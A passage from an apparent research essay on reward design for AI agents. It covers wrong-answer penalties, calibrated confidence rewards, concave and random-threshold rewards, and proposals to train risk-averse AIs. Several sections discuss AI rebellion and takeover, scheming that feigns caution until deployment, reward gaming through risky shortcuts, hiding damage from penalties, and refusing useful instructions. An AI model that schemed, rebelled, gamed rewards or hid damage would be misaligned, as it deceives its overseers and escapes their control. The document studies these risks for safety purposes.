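The pessimistic adversary explains the change. It can shift an attempt's probability from right answers to wrong ones, but it can't affect an abstention, which has only one outcome. Under pass/fail grading, that shift could never make an attempt worse than an abstention, because both a wrong answer and an abstention scored 0.

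Risk aversion does nothing here that a larger penalty could not do. A utility function over three outcomes has three values, but adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them by a positive number changes no decision. So we can set the value of a right answer to 1 and that of an abstention to 0, and the only number left is the value of a wrong answer. For exponential utility with a penalty of 1, that value works out to −e^β. An agent with β = 1 therefore behaves exactly like a risk-neutral agent that faces a penalty of 2.72. There are at least four ways to make an agent answer only above a confidence of 0.75:

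| Objective | Wrong-answer penalty | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3 | none |
| Exponential utility | 1 | β = 1.10 |
| CVaR | 1 | α = 0.5 |
| Variance penalty | 1 | λ = 0.67 |

For exponential utility the equivalence covers every strategy, but for CVaR and the variance penalty it covers only the choice between giving one answer and abstaining. Suppose an agent drafts an answer, checks it, and submits it only if the check succeeds, and that it is right 60% of the time, wrong 12% and silent 28%. With a penalty of 3, this strategy averages 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24, which is better than the 0 from never answering. With a penalty of 1 and CVaR at α = 0.5, the worst half of outcomes consists of the 12% that score −1, the 28% that score 0 and a further 10% that score +1. That half averages −0.04, so never answering is better.

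Yet once the check has succeeded, the answer is right with probability 0.60/0.72, or about 0.83, and the same CVaR agent would choose to submit it. Nested measures avoid this inconsistency over time. A plain penalty also avoids it, and ordinary training can use one directly, so it is usually the better choice.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

With a penalty, someone has to choose the threshold in advance. The alternative is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for stating that confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual pass/fail reward minus the squared error of q, as in the quadratic scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

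If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

As with the quadratic rule, a model maximizes its expected score by stating its true confidence, p. That score is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.36 if it states 0.6 but only 0.20 if it states 1.

This reward is closely related to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that scoring rules of this type are mixtures of threshold scores. Suppose abstaining earns t and the model answers whenever q is above t. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, then doubling the average and subtracting 1, gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once, and whoever uses the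 answer can choose one later.

Risk aversion would be harmful here. Under exponential utility, the best report satisfies

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)] = 2βq

so a model with β = 1 that is 80% sure of its answer would state a confidence of about 56%. It would understate its confidence because a lower q narrows the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

Some scoring rules for confidence are unsafe to add to a correctness reward. The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, also makes honest reports optimal. But when a model is unsure, its expected penalty can exceed its expected reward for correctness. A model that is less than about 65% sure then does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which has no penalty.

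Damani and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Training with the logarithmic score led it to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its confidence was perfectly accurate but it was never right. When trained with the squared error, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. The collapse didn't happen on real questions, where accuracy was slightly lower with the logarithmic score (59.5%) than with the squared error (62.1%).

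Their main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One training set had 20,000 questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers removed one or both of the necessary ones, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote out its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. The comparison model was trained with a pass/fail reward and was asked for its confidence only during testing.

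Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by stated confidence.

| Test questions | Accuracy, pass/fail | Accuracy, confidence reward | Calibration error, pass/fail | Calibration error, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other question sets, after training on text | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

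The model trained on pass/fail rewards stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 almost every time. The new reward largely corrected this with little or no loss of accuracy, which is strong evidence that overconfidence comes partly from the reward. Asking the pass/fail model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering its calibration error on the text questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

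The new model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions, with a calibration error of 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right. Good calibration also isn't enough for good abstention. A model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence gives no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. On a standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the new model scored 0.69 on the text questions. A separate classifier trained to judge the pass/fail model's answers scored 0.66, so the new model's advantage is mostly that it both answers questions and judges its own answers.

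Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned 0.5 for abstaining. Its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.31. This comparison favours their own method, because the abstention reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one half, and they measured calibration after telling the model never to abstain. They also suggest that rewarding abstention may stop a model from attempting hard questions during training. That effect on learning is separate from which answers should score higher.

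### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

These thresholds describe an agent that maximizes the score. A model that has merely read the rule in its prompt may behave differently.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added the rule to each SimpleQA question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

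Stating the penalty in the prompt did help somewhat. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Penalizing wrong answers also changed which methods looked worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the method, but it raised the score with a stated penalty of 1 from 0.46 to 0.55.

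Models have some internal signal of confidence that could guide abstention. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the questions again with abstention allowed. Low confidence strongly predicted abstention. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, adding a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more.

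They then told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold, but the models did not follow the rule closely. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following the rule would have answered nearly every question.

In November 2026, Moon published a more detailed test on open models. The main set had 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three successive stages of training. They answered short factual questions with prompts that used the wording of Kalai and colleagues. Moon tested the prompts with and without an extra line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

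| Prompt | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The figures are average abstention rates on 500 questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At 0.75, a request for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, and permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%.

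A high, flat abstention rate could be correct if a model believed that nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. Moon acknowledges that this could explain most of the behaviour with the extra line, but it can't explain the behaviour without the line, where some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one. No fixed belief can justify that, and one model did this on up to 40% of the questions.

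Moon also told each model the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so the model did not have to estimate it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers barely changed with the threshold.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, converted the reply into a probability using known results, and kept only the answers above the threshold. This kept 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, the method clearly scored higher than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one question set and applied it to a harder one, the method scored lower at 0.75 than always abstaining.

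Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, but 31% at the stricter 0.5. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75). When asked to reply in a few words, both versions again answered more than 90% of questions at 0.75.

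The results come from small models, short questions and one training recipe, so they don't show that larger or newer models would fail in the same way. They also aren't evidence against putting the penalty in the training reward, since most of these models had only been given a description of it. They do show that an abstention rate alone is poor evidence that a model follows a rule.

### Two wrong answers still cost the same

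A wrong-answer penalty lowers the value of attempting a task relative to abstaining. But once an agent submits an answer, the reward still has only two possible values, 1 and −L, so the theorem applies and the ranking of attempts depends only on their probability of success.

With a penalty of 0.4, Careful averages 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 and Shortcut averages 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02. The agent therefore abstains rather than submit Careful's work but submits Shortcut's, even though Careful's failures are near misses and Shortcut's are wrecks. A penalty of 3 stops Shortcut, but it also stops Bold, which passes 60% of the time and has the highest average quality of the three. A larger penalty makes the agent attempt less, but it never makes the failures less severe.

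*Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that its three categories do not distinguish between errors of different sizes. In the *Nature* version's examples, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for an elevator, and overstating that limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student. Different penalties for different questions can handle the first comparison, because the designer can demand more confidence about elevators than about acronyms.

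Penalizing wrong answers can't make a model prefer the safer of two answers to the same question. Suppose a model thinks an elevator's limit is 800 kg with probability 0.50 and 600 kg with probability 0.45. Answering 800 when the limit is 600 could get someone killed, while answering 600 when the limit is 800 would only mean a few more trips. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −0.5, answering 800 averages 0.25 and answering 600 averages 0.175, so the model answers 800. With a penalty above 1 it abstains. No penalty makes it answer 600, because 800 is more likely to be right.

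## Risk aversion over the quality, damage or resources behind the verdict

To make a model answer 600, a designer has to score the consequences of each answer, so that overstating the elevator's limit is penalized more than understating it. This would also separate Careful from Shortcut. Some researchers therefore apply risk aversion to the underlying outcome instead of the verdict. That outcome might be the quality of the work, the damage it does or the resources the agent ends up with.

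### Quality instead of the verdict

Suppose the reward is the quality of the attempt, from 0 to 100. An agent that maximizes average quality rejects Shortcut without any risk aversion, but it still prefers Bold to Careful. It has to be risk-averse to choose Careful.

| Measure applied to quality | Careful | Shortcut | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 52.5 | 18 | 60 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
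| Variance penalty, λ = 0.01 | 52.3 | 10.4 | 36.0 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.02 | 52.3 | 11.8 | 36.6 |

The worst half of Careful's attempts all have a quality of 50. The worst half of Bold's average 20, because they consist of the 40% of attempts that score 0 and a further 10% that score 100. Careful beats Bold at any CVaR level below about 0.81, any variance weight above about 0.003 and any exponential strength above about 0.006. The pessimistic adversary can now push Bold towards 0 but can't push Careful below 50.

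Careful isn't obviously the better choice for the agent. If a developer runs the agent on hundreds of unrelated tasks and quality measures everything of value, Bold produces about 14% more in total. The choice also depends on the scale, because if a wreck scores −20 instead of 0, Bold's average drops to 52 and Careful has the higher average. A designer who can include the full harm of a wreck in the score may therefore not need a risk measure, but has a reason to use one if they suspect that the score understates bad results.

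Risk measures can affect training when language models learn from graded scores. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tests Chaudhary and colleagues' method of applying CVaR to a reward model's scores. On the least favourable prompts, the method earned a higher average reward than ordinary fine-tuning and the other baselines. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* makes the risk level an input to a single policy, so users can choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it.

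### Why a pass mark invites spreading

A pass/fail reward can push an agent towards extreme results even when gambling gains nothing on average. Let m be the agent's average quality and T the pass mark, with m below T, and suppose the agent can spread its results in any way that keeps the average the same. Quality can't go below 0, so the passing attempts alone contribute at least T × p to the average. Therefore

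p ≤ m/T

and the agent reaches this limit by going all or nothing, with a quality of exactly T in a fraction m/T of attempts and 0 in the rest.

Careful's failures have a quality of 50. If the agent could take a fair gamble with that unfinished work, ending with 60 five times in six and 0 otherwise, its success probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.875. Average quality would stay at 52.5, but one attempt in eight would end with a quality of 0. A roulette player who has 50 and needs 100 faces the same problem, and on a wheel with no house advantage succeeds half the time.

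Shortcut is a much worse gamble because it lowers average quality, but an agent with a pass/fail reward still takes it. An agent already above the pass mark has the opposite incentive, to avoid gambles. If it were sure of a quality of 70, it would reject a coin flip between 50 and 100, although the coin flip averages 75.

### Rewards that are never convex

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. A reward is convex over a range of outcomes if a gamble between the two ends earns more on average than a certain outcome with the same average, and concave if the gamble earns less. A pass/fail reward is convex around the pass mark, because a gamble between 0 and 60 that averages 50 sometimes earns the reward, while a certain 50 earns nothing.

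*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) models an employer who can see only the final output. The employer offers a rule that turns output into pay, and the worker chooses how hard to work. The worker then privately sees an intermediate output x and may freely replace it with any gamble whose average is x. The employer then sees the result and pays. A portfolio manager, for example, can take bigger risks late in a bad year.

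At each x, such a worker can earn the highest average pay that any fair gamble offers. These values form the concave closure of the pay rule, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the rule. For a pass mark of 60, the closure is x/60 up to the mark and 1 above it. A worker at x = 50 can therefore earn an average of 5/6 by gambling.

The employer could pay 5/6 for a result of 50. The worker would earn the same on average, have the same reason to work hard, and gain nothing by gambling. This substitution is the main step in the proof that an employer who is not risk-seeking does at least as well with a rule that makes the worker's utility concave in output. Barron and colleagues call the requirement that utility be concave the "no-gaming constraint".

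Any increasing, concave reward that gives 0 for a quality of 0 ranks Careful above Shortcut. A quality of 50 then earns at least five sixths as much as a quality of 60, so Careful's average reward is at least 0.875 times the reward for 60, while Shortcut's is 0.30 times that reward.

For a risk-neutral worker who can't be made to pay the employer, the best pay rule is a straight line in output. The employer would like to concentrate pay on the highest outputs, which are the strongest evidence of effort, but any such rule is convex and encourages gambling. A straight line is as close as the employer can get without rewarding gambling. If gambling has a cost that rises with its variance, the best rule can be slightly convex, and it approaches a straight line as that cost falls.

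*Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) also lets the agent control the riskiness of a portfolio, but finds that under general conditions the best contract is pass/fail, with a fixed bonus when the return is above a threshold. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to the gambles available, since the worker in their model can choose any fair gamble. Which model better fits a trained agent depends on how many ways it can gamble with its work. I expect Barron and colleagues' model to be closer for a coding agent, which can rewrite any part of a program at the last minute, and designers are unlikely to foresee every gamble it could take.

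A concave reward does not always prefer Careful to Bold. A linear reward is concave, but it gives the plain average, which favours Bold. The concave closure above, which gives partial credit up to the pass mark, scores Careful 0.875, Bold 0.60 and Shortcut 0.30. Careful beats Bold under this reward because Bold's 100s earn no extra credit.

### A pass mark drawn at random

A designer can also add caution while keeping the reward at 1 or 0, by drawing the pass mark at random for each attempt. Let U(x) be the chance that the mark is at or below x. An attempt with quality x then passes with probability U(x), so the overall success probability is

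p = E[U(quality)]

which is the expected utility of quality, with U as the utility function. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, show that this works in both directions. Anyone who maximizes expected utility, with a bounded and continuous utility function, behaves as if they were maximizing the chance of beating an independent random benchmark.

Suppose U(x) = √(x/100). The designer can set a random pass mark that work of quality x meets with probability U(x) by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1, squaring it and multiplying by 100. Careful then passes about 72% of the time (0.25 × √0.6 + 0.75 × √0.5 ≈ 0.72). Bold passes 60% of the time, because a quality of 100 always passes and a quality of 0 never does. Shortcut passes 23% of the time.

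The theorem about pass/fail rewards still holds, and the agent still maximizes its chance of passing. But that chance now depends on the quality of attempts that fall short of 60.

Caution requires a concave U, which means low marks are more likely than high ones. Castagnoli and Li Calzi likewise describe a risk-averse person's benchmark as putting the most weight on the worst outcomes. If the mark is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the result is the plain average again.

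Making the mark slightly uncertain doesn't help. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) point out in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* that an uncertain target clustered around one value gives an S-shaped utility, which is risk-seeking below that value and risk-averse above it. If the mark is uniform between 50 and 70, for example, Shortcut still beats Careful.

| Reward | Careful | Shortcut | Bold |
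|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark of 60 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Random mark, uniform from 50 to 70 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Random mark, uniform from 0 to 100 | 0.525 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Random mark, U(x) = √(x/100) | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Partial credit up to 60 | 0.875 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The agent must not learn the mark before it acts, because if it knows that today's mark is 60, it again has a reason to gamble. The mark must also be independent of the agent's results. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which this independence holds. Grading on a curve breaks the independence, because a hard task lowers both the agent's quality and the mark.

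If a designer can measure quality exactly, a reward of √(quality/100) gives the same average as a random mark with less noise. A random mark is more useful when a grader can only make comparisons, such as whether a patch is better than a randomly chosen reference solution. Software tests can also be sampled at random. Let f be the fraction of tests that a patch passes. Requiring every test to pass, as SWE-bench does, sets a fixed mark at f = 1. Checking one randomly chosen test gives an average reward of f. Rewarding a patch if it passes at least one of two randomly chosen tests gives an average of 1 − (1 − f)², which is concave. This last rule would accept many faulty patches, so it makes sense for training but not for deciding what to deploy.

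### Damage as a separate cost

Quality and damage can't always be measured on one scale. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* warns that treating utility as the chance of meeting a target works well for a single attribute but needs caution with several. Instead of combining quality and damage, a designer can keep the pass/fail reward and put a separate limit on damage.

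Suppose each of Careful's failures takes one hour to repair, and each failure of Shortcut or Bold takes 40 hours.

| Strategy | Success probability | Chance of serious damage | Average damage in worst half (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.70 | 40 |
| Bold | 0.60 | 0.40 | 32 |

If the agent maximizes its success probability subject to a worst-half average of at most 35 hours, it can't use Shortcut and chooses Bold. If the limit is 10 hours, it has to use Careful. If the constraint is instead a 50% limit on the probability of serious damage, it chooses Bold.

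A limit on the probability of damage still treats damage as pass/fail. If Shortcut's failures did 4,000 hours of damage instead of 40, the limit would allow or forbid Shortcut just as before, whereas CVaR would reflect the increase. The limit also gives the agent no reason to stay below it. With a limit of 10%, the agent does best by playing Bold on a quarter of its attempts and Careful on the rest, which raises its success probability from 0.25 to about 0.34 and brings the probability of damage up to the limit.

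The alternative is to penalize damage by subtracting k for every hour of repair. Careful beats Shortcut once k is above about 0.002, and beats Bold once k is above about 0.023. A small penalty is enough to stop the worst long shot here, but a designer has to guess its size in advance, and a limit is often easier to state.

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on such limits, including CVaR methods by Chow and colleagues from 2015 and methods that maximize the probability of reaching a target. They criticize most of these methods for measuring risk on the accumulated return, which mixes the cost of an attempt with whether it succeeded.

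One method reverses the roles of reward and limit. A warehouse vehicle, for example, must have at least a required probability of reaching its loading dock without hitting anyone, and it uses as little battery as it can while meeting that requirement. If no policy can meet it, the agent maximizes the probability of success instead. Training also has to correct for discounting, which can make a slow but reliable route look unreliable. In simulated robot tasks, the method had much lower costs than competing methods and consistently met the required probabilities.

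Under this approach, the agent chooses the least damaging of the three strategies that meets a minimum success probability. With a minimum of 0.25 it chooses Careful, and with a minimum of 0.5 it chooses Bold. It chooses Shortcut only if the minimum is between 0.25 and 0.30 and Bold is unavailable.

### Risk aversion over the agent's own resources

The most ambitious proposal applies risk aversion to what the agent itself gains or loses. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider a misaligned AI, which is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might rebel, with a small chance of success but an enormous gain if it succeeds. If it fails, developers will shut it down or modify it, which they might do anyway.

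Developers could pay the AI to cooperate, so that it has something to lose. But a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion over their wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

This is exponential utility again, with α in the role of β. Their running example uses α = 0.01 per dollar.

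Suppose the AI gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay x dollars. Failure and broken promises both leave it with nothing. Its utility can't exceed 1, however large the prize, so rebellion is worth at most 0.50. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.50 once x is about $394. That amounts to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

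For rebellion with a success probability r and payment with a probability c, the necessary payment is

x = −(1/α) log(1 − r/c)

The table uses r = 0.5 and rounds up.

| Chance that humans pay | Payment, α = 0.01 | Payment, α = 0.000001 | Payment to a risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $394 | $3.94 million | 98% of the universe |
| 0.60 | $180 | $1.80 million | 83% of the universe |
| 0.90 | $82 | $0.82 million | 56% of the universe |

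An AI with the smaller α is nearly risk-neutral about sums of around $1,000, but a large company could still afford the payment it would require. If the AI thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as payment is to arrive, though, no payment is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and expect the method to work on AIs that are not yet sure of winning. Those AIs could reveal their misalignment or do safety research in exchange for payment.

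The AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe because its utility function u levels off. Following Castagnoli and Li Calzi, u can also be read as the distribution function of a random target that averages 1/α. With α = 0.01, the AI acts as if it needed an unknown sum averaging $100 and cared only about the chance of having enough. Above a few hundred dollars, more money hardly raises that chance.

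As α grows, the random target shrinks towards zero and the AI maximizes its chance of getting something. The reward is then pass/fail again, with the pass mark just above zero. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 99% chance of stealing $10 with a 51% chance of a $394 payment for cooperating. With α = 0.01, stealing is worth 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so the AI cooperates. Above an α of about 0.07, it steals. Likewise, an agent with exponential utility of strength above about 0.18 would prefer a sure quality of 5, which is close to worthless, to Bold's 60% chance of 100.

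One reason to choose this utility function is that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion makes the same choices whatever its wealth and whatever independent risks it faces elsewhere. Trainers can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing what the AI already owns or expects to receive. The function also avoids a standard argument against risk aversion, which is that many independent gambles may be attractive together even when each one alone is not. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion that rejects each gamble also rejects the whole set.

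This kind of risk aversion would not stop an agent from choosing Shortcut. Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI can be cautious about its own money and still do whatever its payments encourage, much as hedge funds pay cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money. One of their training methods sets the AI's payments so that its expected utility rises with its expected reward. If the reward is pass/fail, the AI gets one payment for a pass and another for a failure, so it does best by maximizing p. It would turn down a risky rebellion but keep choosing Shortcut, unless the payment also fell with the damage.

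The proposal could also backfire. An AI that cares about human welfare and has this kind of utility function might refuse a useful instruction because it slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe. For this reason, Thornley and MacAskill recommend against combining their utility function with unconstrained welfare maximization. Caution might also just postpone rebellion until the AI is nearly certain to succeed, whereas a gambling AI might try early, fail and alert everyone. But an early attempt is convincing evidence only if it gets fairly far, in which case it might succeed. A bribed confession is less dramatic evidence, but it doesn't put anyone in danger.

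### Does caution learned at low stakes hold at high stakes?

Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so the proposal depends on caution learned on small gambles carrying over to much larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, published the first tests of this in July 2026 in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The safe option, "Cooperate", gave a higher chance of a modest sum, and "Rebel" gave a lower chance of an enormous one.

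| Training on low-stakes gambles | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | 70% |
| Fine-tuning that includes questions with exactly tied options | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |

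The effects appeared again in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. A reward model trained on the same kind of data did much better, scoring the cautious reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, but recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. The best models still chose "Rebel" about a third of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

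I think the benchmark makes generalization look somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because at high stakes a model can often find the cautious choice by picking the option with the smaller chance of ruin. In one question, an agent with $70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if the gamble fails. With α = 0.01, losing everything is so bad in utility terms that only its probability matters, so the option with a 14% chance of ruin is better than the one with a 22% chance. The benchmark has a separate set of questions on which too much caution is wrong, and these would catch a model that always picked the smaller chance of ruin.

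The follow-up *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had learned a preference or only a question format. The researchers wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the utility function. They then trained the model to answer without the description as it would with the description in its prompt. The training prompts were open-ended situations and never used the benchmark's menus of numbered probabilities.

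They then changed the format of the test questions, for example by burying the decision in a longer piece of work, requiring a tool call, or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On two Qwen models, of 9 and 27 billion parameters, the best character-trained versions chose the right option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on the benchmark's own format. When the questions no longer listed options, the benchmark-trained versions often reused the answer template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble.

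The 90% and 95% figures are for the best of 12 descriptions, so they overstate the method's performance. On two Gemma models, of 12 and 31 billion parameters, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test how much risk it should accept. All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, though they weren't trained to. General ability barely changed.

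Any intervention starts from how models behave without special training, so that behavior matters too. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a coin flip that paid either half or one and a half times some amount, and looked for the sure payment that each model valued as much as the flip. A risk-neutral model would accept no less than the flip's average payout. The table shows how much less the models accepted.

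| Model | Average prize of $10 | Average prize of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | under 4% | under 4% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 | 1.25% | 50% |

The last row is calculated from the formula. Most of the frontier models are more cautious than the target at $10, and all of them are far less cautious at $10 million. A test with small sums would not have predicted how any of them behaved with large ones. Qwen3-8B, the main subject of the July experiments, was risk-neutral at every scale, so those experiments may be weak evidence about models whose caution already varies with the stakes.

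Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models are generally closer to risk-neutral than older ones, apparently because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the larger one. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, and Opus 5.5 often refuses to choose. Some evidence suggests that training can change such habits. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of adjusting risk preferences and found further training more effective than prompting. It also found that the utility functions that best fit models' choices are often not concave, so there are ranges where the models would accept an unfavourable gamble.

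All of these tests use hypothetical written choices. No benchmark score would reveal an AI that already has large ambitions, understands that it is in training, and gives cautious answers until it is deployed and can rebel. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method fails against such an AI, but argue that training for risk aversion makes one less likely to arise, because the rule is simple and easy to reward accurately, and because the AI can keep almost any goal as long as it pursues that goal cautiously. Critics doubt that caution would survive in an AI that became badly misaligned despite the rest of its training. A cautious schemer might also be too wary to accept any deal. I find the argument about accurate rewards stronger than the prediction that caution will generalize, since the main evidence for that prediction so far is a 70% score on a written test.

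### Outcomes that nobody can measure

Every method in this section needs some record of the underlying outcome, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the quality of a failed patch. A poor measure may be worse than none, because the agent will learn to raise the measure instead of the quality. The contract models have the same limit. Barron and colleagues mention executives who cut maintenance or research to reach an earnings target, and concave pay based on this quarter's earnings would not reflect damage that appears years later.

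Damage is often easier to measure than quality. A sandbox can record deleted files, or whether a program that ran before the attempt still runs afterwards. Even this rough information separates Careful from Shortcut. But penalizing visible damage gives an agent a reason to hide it.

When measuring every outcome is expensive, random audits can replace full measurement. If inspectors examine one failed attempt in 20 and the designer multiplies the penalty for a wreck by 20, the average penalty is the same as if they had examined every failure. An average penalty of just over 0.07 per wreck makes Careful beat Shortcut, so the penalty for each wreck that inspectors find must be about 1.5. Audits add a third value to the reward, so risk aversion now matters, and a risk-averse agent will respond more strongly to a rare large penalty than a risk-neutral one would.

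When the result will only become clear later, the designer can postpone payment. Thornley and MacAskill suggest this for research on AI safety, where a bad plan can look sound for years. In their example, a promise of $394 today becomes a promise of about $633 if evaluation takes five years. They also suggest audits, and debates in which a second AI criticizes the work. A risk-neutral AI that hopes to take over would accept a small chance of exposure, while a cautious one would give more weight to the safe payment.

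On some tasks, neither inspection nor waiting will ever reveal whether an outcome was a near miss or a wreck. The training signal is then the same for both, whatever risk measure the designer uses, so the designer has to train caution on tasks with measurable outcomes and hope that it carries over to the rest.

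## Whether caution belongs in training or at submission

A developer can build caution into an agent's training reward, or train the agent on a plain pass/fail reward and add caution later, when choosing which of its results to submit. Researchers who train language models to answer questions disagree about which is better. Some include a penalty for wrong answers in the training reward, so that the model learns when to say "I don't know". Others train for accuracy alone and then withhold the answers that look unreliable. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can still learn to solve hard problems while it is learning to be cautious.

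### Putting the penalty into training

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest version, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. It used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the CRAG set of factual questions.

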